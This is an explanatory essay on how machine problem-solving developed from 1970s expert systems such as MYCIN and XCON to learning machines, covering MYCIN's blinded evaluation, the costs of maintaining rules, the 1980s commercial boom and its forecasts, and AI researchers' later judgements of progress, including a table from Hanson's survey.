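# How machine problem-solving has grown since the expert systems of the 1970s, and whether the growth will continue

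## Expert systems, learning machines and what it means to extend a trend

Machine problem-solving is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with tasks that people do by judgement, such as diagnosing an infection, translating a letter or writing a program. Since the 1970s researchers have taken two main approaches. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules and facts supplied by human specialists. A learning machine is a system whose builders fit its behaviour to data or feedback instead of writing it out as rules. Commercial AI relied mainly on expert systems in the 1980s and relies mainly on learning machines now. Any estimate of how fast machine abilities have grown, or how long the growth will last, has to cover the shift from one to the other, and the abilities of the two kinds of system grow for different reasons.

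### How an expert system works

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the developers' book, describes the two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine is the general program that applies them. A rule has the form "if A and B, then C", and the engine can chain rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the data, so if A is true, one rule may lead from A to B and another from B to C. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining. It started from the goal of finding out about C, looked up the rules that conclude something about C, then the rules that would establish their conditions, and so on until it reached a plain fact about the patient,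 which it requested from the physician. Because the medical knowledge was separate from the engine, the developers could change a rule without rewriting the program, and could also have MYCIN explain its advice by displaying the reasoning behind it.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical MYCIN rule. If an organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard laboratory stain), has the spherical shape of a coccus and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, at 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor. The specialist who supplied the rule chose it from a scale running from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain), where zero means no evidence or evidence that balances out. When the laboratory findings were uncertain too, as they often were, MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplied it by the strength of the rule. If a rule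 has strength 0.8 and its three conditions are believed at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Several rules may support the same conclusion. Suppose one supports it at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 between itself and certainty, and the second closes half of that gap:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order makes no difference, and the total can never pass 1. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains these numbers in terms of probability. A certainty factor measures a change in belief. When it is positive, it equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. So 0.6 corresponds to a λ of 2.5, and 0.5 to a λ of 2. For independent pieces of evidence the ratios multiply, which gives 5, and (5 − 1)/5 is 0.8 again. The arithmetic is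 sound, but 0.8 is easy to misread as an 80% probability. If streptococcus had a 1% chance before the tests, multiplying its odds by five raises that to just under 5%.

The certainty-factor formula overcounts evidence that is not independent. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports each raise one's belief that thousands have died in the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. If all the reports come from the same telephone interview, they deserve little more weight than one report, but the formula gives them as much weight as if they were independent.

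This flaw matters because the appeal of rules was that people could add them one at a time. The MYCIN developers had assumed that a specialist could write a new rule without examining the others. But they report in *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the same book, that some specialists needed to see similar rules before they could settle on a certainty factor, and sometimes had to understand how the engine would use the new rule. A specialist proposed a rule, a programmer called a knowledge engineer entered it and reran old cases, and the two discussed whatever had gone wrong. The specialist then tried new cases until more problems turned up, and the cycle repeated. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call getting specialists' knowledge into a program a "well-known and crucial bottleneck".

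Industry ran into the same constraint. R1, later named XCON, checked and completed customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, it grew from 700 rules to about 3,500 while developers put in more than 50 person-years of work. That is roughly one additional rule per person per week, though writing the rules probably went faster, since the total presumably includes other engineering work.

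### How a learning machine works

A learning machine starts as a formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose useful values nobody knows in advance. To find them, the builders need examples and a measure of error. For instance, a formula with one parameter, *w*, might predict an output by multiplying the input by *w*. If *w* starts at 0.5 and the example pairs an input of 2 with a correct output of 3, the prediction is 1, which misses by 2, and the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the direction in which to move *w* to reduce the error, and how steeply the error falls in that direction. One small correction takes *w* to 0.9 and the error to 1.44, and a second takes *w* to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52. Training repeats this over a great many examples. A neural network, the type of learning machine behind most current systems, arranges simple calculations in layers and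 may have billions of parameters, but it is trained by the same cycle of prediction, error and correction.

For MYCIN's problem, the examples would be old patient records, each with its laboratory findings and the organism that doctors confirmed. Nobody would write the streptococcus rule, but if gram-positive cocci in chains do point to streptococcus, training would push the parameters toward values that give that answer. In a large network the regularity would be spread over many numbers, so a physician could not read it as she could read a rule. That is a real loss, because developers valued rules partly for being readable.

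A language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, doesn't need specialists to supply its examples, because the text itself contains the correct answers. Developers usually then train the model further, using people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests.

Extending an expert system takes the time of scarce, busy specialists who can put what they know into words, while extending a learning machine takes data and computing power. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, rises roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A company with enough money can buy a hundred times more of it, but could never hire a hundred times more infectious-disease consultants. Specialists still matter as sources of examples and judges of answers, and in fields where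 nobody kept good records, a shortage of data limits growth as the shortage of specialists' time once did. But the main constraint is now computing hardware, which factories can produce, and this is why so many forecasts of AI begin with computing power.

### From rules to agents

The two approaches overlapped for longer than short histories suggest. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data, in the mid-1960s, and MYCIN grew out of it. By 1970 Donald Waterman had a program that derived rules for playing poker from examples, and Meta-DENDRAL did something similar for chemistry. MYCIN's developers thought that learning from large databases might automate much of the work of acquiring knowledge, but they did not try this in MYCIN.

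Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. Some of the founders then thought human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, at least as well, might be a couple of decades away. In the 1970s much of the field turned to narrow expert programs, partly because the general problem had proved hard. Commercial success followed in the early 1980s, and Muehlhauser thinks the excitement then was about useful narrow products, with little talk of HLMI.

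Historians disagree about when the first AI winter happened, a period when funding and interest fell after AI failed to meet expectations. Some date its start to around 1973, when government support shrank in the United States and Britain, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Another downturn followed the expert-system boom, and by the 1990s, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, the computer industry had mostly stopped using the term "expert system".

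Statistical methods took over much of the research in the 1990s and 2000s. Some of the shift came from within expert-systems research. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe argued for using networks grounded in probability theory to replace the scheme that Shortliffe had helped to invent. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, spread quickly after one such network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Large language models followed in the late 2010s and reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers have since turned them into agents, which use software tools over many steps to complete a task.

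### What a trend line runs through

The easiest way to plot a trend through this history is to use inputs, meaning money, training compute or, for expert systems, the number of rules. Inputs are well recorded over long periods, but they measure what builders put in rather than how well the system performs. XCON shows how loosely the two can be related. Its rules increased fivefold, but its performance at the original task certainly did not improve fivefold. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the added rules refined what it already did, while the rest let it handle new types of computer or widened the job to include things like cable layout.

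Scores on tasks come closer to measuring ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, and a game rating serves much the same purpose. But it is hard to know what else a high score implies. According to a recollection that Muehlhauser cites, some early researchers believed that getting a machine to play chess well would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Machines eventually beat the world champion, but the programs that did so could only play chess.

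Usefulness at work is what an employer or a patient cares about, and it is the hardest to measure. It depends on price, speed, trust and how well the system fits with everything around it. Bobrow and colleagues describe a program for interpreting oil-well measurements at the company Schlumberger, whose first version was so slow that it would have delayed the people it was meant to help. MYCIN did well when specialists judged its advice, but it never entered routine hospital use. Inputs or scores can therefore rise steeply while usefulness barely changes, and people who disagree about whether AI is "really" advancing are often looking at different measures.

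### What extending the line assumes

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. This requires a unit that keeps its meaning over time. Dollars can be corrected for inflation, and an arithmetic operation is much the same in any decade, allowing for differences in numerical precision. Percentage scores are harder to compare. Going from 85% to 95% may be far harder than going from 40% to 50% if the remaining problems are the difficult ones. Benchmarks also reach saturation, where the best systems score so high that their results no longer differ meaningfully, and the curve flattens even if the systems keep improving. Newer measures, such as the length of task a system can complete or an index that pools many benchmarks, are attempts to create a scale without that ceiling.

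It also requires knowing which curve to extend. In exponential growth a quantity doubles at a fixed interval, its doubling time. An S-curve looks the same at first and then levels off. Here are two quantities that both start at 1 and at first double about once a year, where the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
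| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Five years of data with a measurement error of a few per cent would not be enough to tell these two trends apart, though their forecasts differ by a factor of more than thirty by year 15. Fitting the data more carefully does not help much. Outside knowledge about where a ceiling might lie would help, but there is little of that for machine ability.

Finally, extending a trend assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. Training compute has grown because chips became cheaper and budgets rose much faster than the economy, which budgets cannot do indefinitely. New sources of growth can also appear. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the growth of rule bases might have predicted the supply of specialists correctly and still missed the later gains, which came from systems that did not need hand-written rules. A forecast that starts from inputs also assumes that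 a second curve, relating inputs to ability, will hold. That curve also comes from past data, so extending it raises the same questions about units, shape and causes.

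## What became of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

### MYCIN against physicians

In an early test of the program MYCIN on blood infections, the specialists judging its advice knew it came from a computer, which may have biased their ratings for or against it. They also disagreed with one another about the right treatment. For the next test, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) mixed the program's prescriptions with those of human prescribers and concealed which were which. The task was to choose drugs for acute meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, before the laboratory had identified the organism.

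A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each chose a treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. A prescription was acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to his or her own choice or a reasonable alternative.

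| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases most judges accepted, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
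| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, though it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with the hospital's own doctors on the number of cases that most judges accepted. The paper's statistical test rules out all ten prescribers being equally good, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the faculty, since the low scores of the student and the resident could account for much of the difference. It seems safest to conclude that MYCIN did about as well as specialists at this task.

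MYCIN's score of 65% for treating meningitis is better than it sounds, because the judges disagreed so often that nobody could have come close to 100%. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and so rejected MYCIN's choice. MYCIN was also fairly sparing with drugs. In eight of the cases the hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs, though one or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

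Yu and colleagues attributed the small sample of ten cases to the time the judges needed to rate 100 prescriptions, and added that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence. A more basic limit is that MYCIN worked from summaries written by someone who had already examined the patient and noticed what mattered, which is a good part of a physician's skill. The test also did not address whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost or who would be liable for its mistakes. MYCIN never entered routine hospital use, so its developers never got to answer those questions.

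### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

XCON, the order-checking program at the Digital Equipment Corporation, became part of daily work. Customers could choose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out necessary ones. Technical editors had checked each order by hand, which delayed production, and several attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version of XCON in 1980.

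According to Polit's insider account, *R1 And Beyond*, the first version had about 750 rules and could handle many orders, but Digital could not yet depend on it. Most of the engineers who took it over had no background in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules. By around 1984 it had 2,500 and was handling every order for the VAX-11 computers that Digital made in the United States. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200 after seven years, so the number of rules had doubled about every 2.3 years from the original 750.

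About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues, largely because Digital kept changing its products. That is about 60 rule changes a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

With turnover that high, the size of the team limits the size of the program. Suppose a team can write or revise 1,500 rules a year, and half of all rules need revision annually. With 1,000 rules, upkeep takes 500 of those changes and leaves 1,000 for growth. With 2,000 rules, only 500 are left. At 3,000 rules, upkeep takes all the team's time and the program stops growing, even though nobody has become less productive and no theoretical limit has been reached. The company can hire more people or reduce the work each change takes, and Digital tried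 both. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital trained new maintainers for about a year, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

The rules themselves may also have been a problem. In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections of the expert-system business, a reader who had helped move XCON into Digital says that when McDermott added new rules, the program would often go into an endless loop, and it took hours to find out why. The developers eventually added a kind of clock that forced the rules to run in a set order, which gave up much of the promised benefit of letting the engine choose among them. Ordinary program code handled some of the hardest parts of the job. These are one person's memories from decades later, but they fit the trouble MYCIN's specialists had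 adding rules one at a time.

XCON was worth the trouble to Digital. The textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, puts the savings at an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, gives $25 million, which would still have paid for a large maintenance team. The savings came partly from faster assembly and from giving away fewer components to make up for mistakes in orders. The $15 million gap between the estimates is not surprising, because the savings depend on what the editors would have done without XCON, which nobody could observe.

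### How the boom looked at the time

Digital's success encouraged other companies. According to Russell and Norvig, by 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, saving it an estimated $10 million a year, and another 500 in development. Time reported that DuPont already had 200 systems, with 2,000 expected by 1990, and that IBM had 50 and expected the number to double every year for the next few years.

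These numbers are hard to reconcile, partly because most of DuPont's systems were very small. In *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988), a DuPont executive says that a typical one took about a month of one person's work and saved $100,000 a year. A hundred such systems would save $10 million a year, exactly the textbook's figure. Somebody may have measured the total and the average separately, but the total may just be the average multiplied by the number of systems, in which case it adds no independent evidence.

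*The Rise of the Expert Company* did a lot to publicize the successes of expert systems. It describes how more than twenty companies adopted them and lists systems in use in an appendix. Feigenbaum, who had helped start the field, told *Time* that every system he and his co-authors had looked at had raised productivity more than tenfold. But they were writing a book of success stories, so they had little reason to look at systems that had raised productivity by 10% or had never worked.

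Consultants were almost as enthusiastic. Butler Cox (1987) told its clients that expert systems had moved beyond the experimental stage and that companies would have a limited time to gain an advantage over competitors. It thought that only pioneering companies should have attempted them four years earlier.

A British survey, *Expert systems in UK business*, gave a more sober picture. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins approached fifteen organisations that they expected to have interesting experience, so their sample should, if anything, lean towards success. The most experienced organisations had 8 to 12 systems in operation, a slightly larger group had two to five, and some well-known organisations had none in use yet. Most of the systems were simple and had taken three months to two years of one person's time. Still, the practitioners were very optimistic. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought the optimism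 justified and expected the number of systems in the UK to rise sharply within a year.

The best check on the forecasts comes from a trade newsletter that reviewed its own predictions. At the start of 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) compared the newsletter's forecasts with estimated sales of tools, the software packages that companies bought to build expert systems. The newsletter had forecast that vendors would sell 7,000 mid-sized tools in the United States in 1989, and later estimated that they had sold about 4,500. It had forecast sales of 400 mainframe tools and found about 237, although revenue from them had doubled to about $22 million, close to the forecast of $25 million. Sales of cheap tools for personal computers also fell short of the 70,000 forecast. The newsletter called its methods unscientific and said that its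 guesses usually proved a little high when better information arrived.

Sales were growing, but the forecasts of units sold were too high by a factor of roughly 1.6 after a single year. A forecaster who overestimates growth by that factor every year will be about ten times too high after five years. The best-known forecasting error of the period was about that large. The expert-system market was predicted to reach $4 billion, but it turned out smaller by an order of magnitude, according to Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. The newsletter's tool sales should not be compared directly with the $4 billion, because that figure may well have included hardware and services.

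Cutter Information Corp. still thought that the market was entering 1990 in its best shape for three years, and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. Several vendors had gone out of business, and makers of specialised computers for the AI language Lisp were struggling, but companies that used expert systems were growing more confident. Cutter counted several hundred medium-sized to large systems in use and several thousand smaller ones. DuPont would have owned a large share of the country's expert systems if it had 2,000 by then, so it probably had fewer, or the two companies were counting different things.

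### Which systems lasted

Gill investigated what had happened to the first wave of commercial expert systems. Starting from a catalogue of applications compiled in 1987, he traced an important subset by telephone and collected details on each. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, but about a third continued to thrive.

Gill's analysis suggests that the most important causes of failure were managerial, rather than technical or economic. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

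Software Memories puts more weight on the technology. It says expert systems failed commercially because large collections of rules were hard to debug and maintain, because the systems could not make use of data, and because their builders assumed that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. Gill's evidence is better because he went back to particular systems, while Software Memories relies on recollection. But the two explanations overlap more than they seem to, because a design flaw can look like a staffing problem. If only a specially trained person can safely change a program, and training a replacement takes a year, losing one developer may be enough to end its use.

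The reason for the decline matters for judging later systems. If the technology was sound and companies managed it badly, better management could have kept the boom going. If the rules themselves made the systems expensive to maintain, growth would have run into trouble under almost any management. XCON had committed users, its own training programme and savings in the tens of millions, yet it was still becoming harder to change. It is only one system, and a very large one, but it tips the evidence toward the second explanation for large systems. Small ones, such as DuPont's, may have been cheap enough simply to rewrite.

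*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive about expert systems than Gill. It found 440 systems in use by searching publications from those years, 97% of them from 1986 or later. Many of the systems had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. The survey also lists better products, happier customers and more consistent decisions, and calls expert systems "indispensable tools for effective management".

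The two studies can both be accurate because they observed systems at different stages. A company usually writes about a system when it has just started working and its developers are still there and proud of it. If the system is dropped three years later, hardly anybody writes a second article. The survey covered 440 systems when they were new, while Gill followed up on systems later.

Publication also favours successes. Suppose that out of 300 systems, 100 do well and 200 do badly, and that the owners write up 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That produces 60 articles about successes and 20 about failures. Someone who read all 80 would conclude that three-quarters of expert systems succeed, when the real share is a third. The survey was even more selective, because it looked only for systems in operation.

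Secrecy has the opposite effect. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the closer a project came to giving a company a real advantage, the less its owner would reveal about it. The analyst at Software Memories remembers a United Airlines speaker claiming at a small conference in 1984 that a system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. He assumed the speaker had misspoken, but others took the claim seriously. It was a long time before the airline let anyone discuss the system in public again. The published record therefore probably misses some of the most valuable systems as well as most of the failures. Its count of 440 is certainly too low, since the newsletter estimated thousands, but the benefits it describes are likely to be better than average.

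### Two ten-year plans

Most companies wanted a program for one job. Two projects of the 1980s were much more ambitious and had target dates, which makes them easier to judge.

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners hoped for machines that could converse in ordinary language, translate, interpret pictures and reason over large stores of knowledge. Their method was logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. They planned to speed this up by running many processors at once. Governments elsewhere took the plan seriously. Muehlhauser notes that it prompted the founding of a research consortium in the United States, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

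By 1988, Feigenbaum and colleagues, who admired the project's boldness, were reporting that Japanese companies with successful expert systems made little use of its research and built on Lisp and American tools instead. When the project's ten years ended in 1992, it had trained many researchers and produced working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, along with programming languages and an operating system for them. It had not produced machines that could converse or translate nearly as well as its planners had hoped. Industry did not take up its computers, partly because ordinary workstations had improved so quickly.

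The plan ran into difficulty partly because it put the most effort into faster inference, which was not the main obstacle. People still had to supply the rules, however fast the inference engine ran. Acquiring and maintaining that knowledge had been the slow part of the work on MYCIN and XCON.

Expert systems failed on anything outside their narrow subject. Douglas Lenat thought this was because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once or that water runs downhill. His Cyc project, which began at MCC in 1984, aimed to write all of that knowledge down. He expected this to take about ten years and a few hundred person-years of effort. By around the mid-1990s, Cyc was supposed to know enough to start learning mainly by reading, with people only helping.

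Cyc moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and work on it continued for decades. The project took well over a thousand person-years and eventually accumulated tens of millions of statements. Cyc found some specialised uses in business and government, but it did not start teaching itself on schedule, and it never became the general store of common sense that other AI systems relied on.

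Cyc is useful evidence on extrapolating from inputs because it far exceeded its original input target. A forecaster who predicted only how much knowledge people could enter by hand would have been too cautious. The mistake was assuming that general understanding would appear once the collection was large enough. Defenders could reply that the threshold was simply higher than Lenat had guessed, and nothing in the record strictly refutes that. But since the project has already taken several times the planned effort, they would need some independent reason to think that the threshold exists.

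Researchers had worried early on about promises like these. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" discussed whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, described a worst case in which, over the next five years or so, the Fifth Generation and a big American defence programme both failed, start-ups collapsed and funders lost interest. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". The panel also included John McDermott, who had built the first version of XCON, so the worry was not limited to people who thought expert systems were useless.

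The warning about money and reputation held up well. Vendors failed in the late 1980s, and the Fifth Generation disappointed. But the warning would have been a poor guide to what happened inside companies, where, judging by the newsletter, the number of working systems was still rising in 1990. Funding, vendors' sales and use can move in different directions for several years.

### From counting systems to judging ability

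Even a complete count of expert systems would be hard to interpret, because d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found no accepted definition of the term, and some computing departments regarded the systems as ordinary programming. A count would also give each of DuPont's one-month programs the same weight as XCON, which had 6,200 rules. Another hundred small programs at DuPont would raise the total sharply, even if machines could already do everything the new programs did.

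Falling numbers are just as ambiguous, because a program can still do what it did before its owner abandoned it. If Gill is right that most systems were abandoned for managerial reasons, their disappearance is weak evidence of how well they worked. Some of the technology also survived under another name. Software Memories points out that the core of an expert system is now called a rules engine, and companies went on using rules engines for decisions such as those about credit.

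The financial return on an expert system depended heavily on the problem it addressed. According to Time, IBM's first expert system, DEFT, cost about $100,000 at the outset and saved $12 million a year by diagnosing faults in large disk drives during final testing. Much of that 120-fold annual return must reflect how expensive faulty disk drives were to IBM, and a much cleverer program working on a less expensive problem would have saved less.

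If a company relies on a program every day for years and checks the results, that establishes a minimum for what machines can do, at that cost and under those conditions. XCON meets this standard, having processed some 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. The minimum can be far below what machines could do. MYCIN, for example, matched specialists in a blinded test but would not appear in any count of systems in use. The minimum also does not extend to neighbouring tasks. Time noted that the systems of the day had no common sense and no awareness of anything outside their own subject, and researchers at Xerox were still only planning an electronic repairman that could use general knowledge of electricity to diagnose any device it was given.

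## How AI researchers of the 1990s and 2000s judged their progress

AI researchers' opinions are separate evidence of how fast machine abilities grew. Researchers could see much that counts of working expert systems leave out, such as methods that nearly worked, demonstrations that failed on a slightly harder problem, and how far their own specialty still was from what a person can do. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, these opinions come from books, talks and conversations, because Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005 about the arrival of HLMI.

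### Better tools and a neglected goal

Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which Muehlhauser quotes, describes how researchers had grown cautious. The experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s had been fun to watch, but their techniques worked only on carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. Crevier thought researchers were wiser by the end of the 1970s, but the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, doubted that expert systems had brought it closer. He and the AI researcher Roger Schank told Fortune in 1984 that the systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical because computers were cheaper.

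In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) claimed that AI was beginning to move from narrow programs back towards programs with general, humanlike competence. These would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. Today's agents work roughly like this, but they arrived nearly thirty years after he thought the transition was beginning.

Nilsson's later estimates were more guarded. In the 1999 abstract of his talk *AI Rising*, he asked whether the lessons of AI's first fifty years would be enough to produce human-level AI in the next fifty. *Routes to the Summit*, an abstract from around 2006, compares the field to a mountaineering expedition. Researchers climbed the lower slopes quickly, with early successes such as MYCIN, and made optimistic predictions. When the climb got harder, they developed better tools, including networks based on probability and programs that learned by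 trial and error. These tools proved so useful that many researchers left the climb to work on problems in biology, business and defence. Nilsson thought that reaching the summit might take another fifty years or longer.

Minsky was harsher. *Unthinking Machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) reports that he told a symposium that year that AI had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s and "then something went wrong". He said that students were excited about robots that danced or played soccer but weren't making them smarter, and that nobody had a robot that could go into Japan's damaged nuclear reactors and repair them. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, agreed. Minsky was right about the reactors, but he gave little credit for gains elsewhere because he was measuring the field against the kind of general intelligence he had spent his career on.

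### The case for steady gains

The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. When he presented a paper on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, someone asked him how it could be AI, since it used mathematics. Specialists in probability had set up their own conference on uncertainty in AI. When Hanson went back to it in 2012, he found that the rest of the field had come to accept their approach. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he had few complaints about researchers' priorities and doubted that even an ideal choice of topics would have made progress more than twice as fast. If he was right, the wrong turn that Minsky complained of could not have slowed progress very much.

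The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 601 of its 2,247 descriptions as true (26.7%) and only 178 (7.9%) as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought the result "pretty impressive" because he knew how hard the problem was, though an outsider would probably call such a program hopeless.

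Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, described larger gains to Hanson in 2014. He said that over twenty years, speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable. Search engines had far surpassed people at finding pages relevant to a query and did fairly well at leaving out irrelevant ones. Norvig thought answering deeper questions still had far to go. The systems he cited all depended on statistics and large amounts of data, and millions of people used them.

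Norvig and Minsky hardly contradict each other, since machine translation made rapid progress over those twenty years while work on giving machines common sense made very little.

### Jobs as a measure, and the meeting of 2006

Nilsson's 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* proposed an "employment test" for measuring the field's progress, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs includes proofreader, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant.

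People can at least count jobs, but the score could move in jumps. Suppose each of 100 jobs consists of twenty tasks, and machines learn nineteen of the twenty in every job. The score is still 0, because no machine can do a whole job. If machines then learn the last task in each job, the score rises to 100, although that step is only a twentieth of the total progress. Counting tasks would give a smoother line, but somebody would have to decide what counts as one task.

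In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched the field. One of the meeting's three aims was to assess how far AI had progressed (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). The organisers asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never", so at most 18% expected it sooner. In the 1972 survey, by contrast, nearly three-fifths of computer scientists had expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years.

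The poll is weak evidence that confidence had collapsed. Nobody knows how many people answered it, and Muehlhauser suspects that many of them were students. Some may also have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, so they could have answered "never" even if they expected machines to do every job on Nilsson's list. The phrase probably came from the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which Moor quotes. The proposal included the conjecture that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and any other feature of intelligence. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the original workshop, was more optimistic and expected "a lot of progress in the next few years", according to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006).

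The field's professional association, AAAI, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. Its chairs reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which machines would rapidly design better and better machines. People could hold that view of the future whether they thought AI had come a long way or had hardly started.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson asked people who had worked in a subfield of AI for about twenty years to estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered, measured from where it stood twenty years earlier. He also asked whether progress had sped up. He had them judge the subfield as researchers had conceived it at the start of the period, because in hindsight anyone can define a field around whatever went well.

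Hanson's own estimate in 2012, for areas related to probability, was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He then collected answers until 2017 from people he met at conferences and private events, adding each to his original post.

| Year | Subfield | Respondent | Share of distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Uncertainty in AI | A few conference attendees | 5–10% | Steady |
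| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level at the start | No answer |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Faster |
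| 2014 | Early stages of human vision | Timothy Meese | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | None in particular | Margaret Boden | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | Big-data analysis | David Kelley | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz | At human level at the start, now beyond it | No answer |
| 2016 | Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
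| 2016 | Robotics | Jeff Legault | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | No answer |

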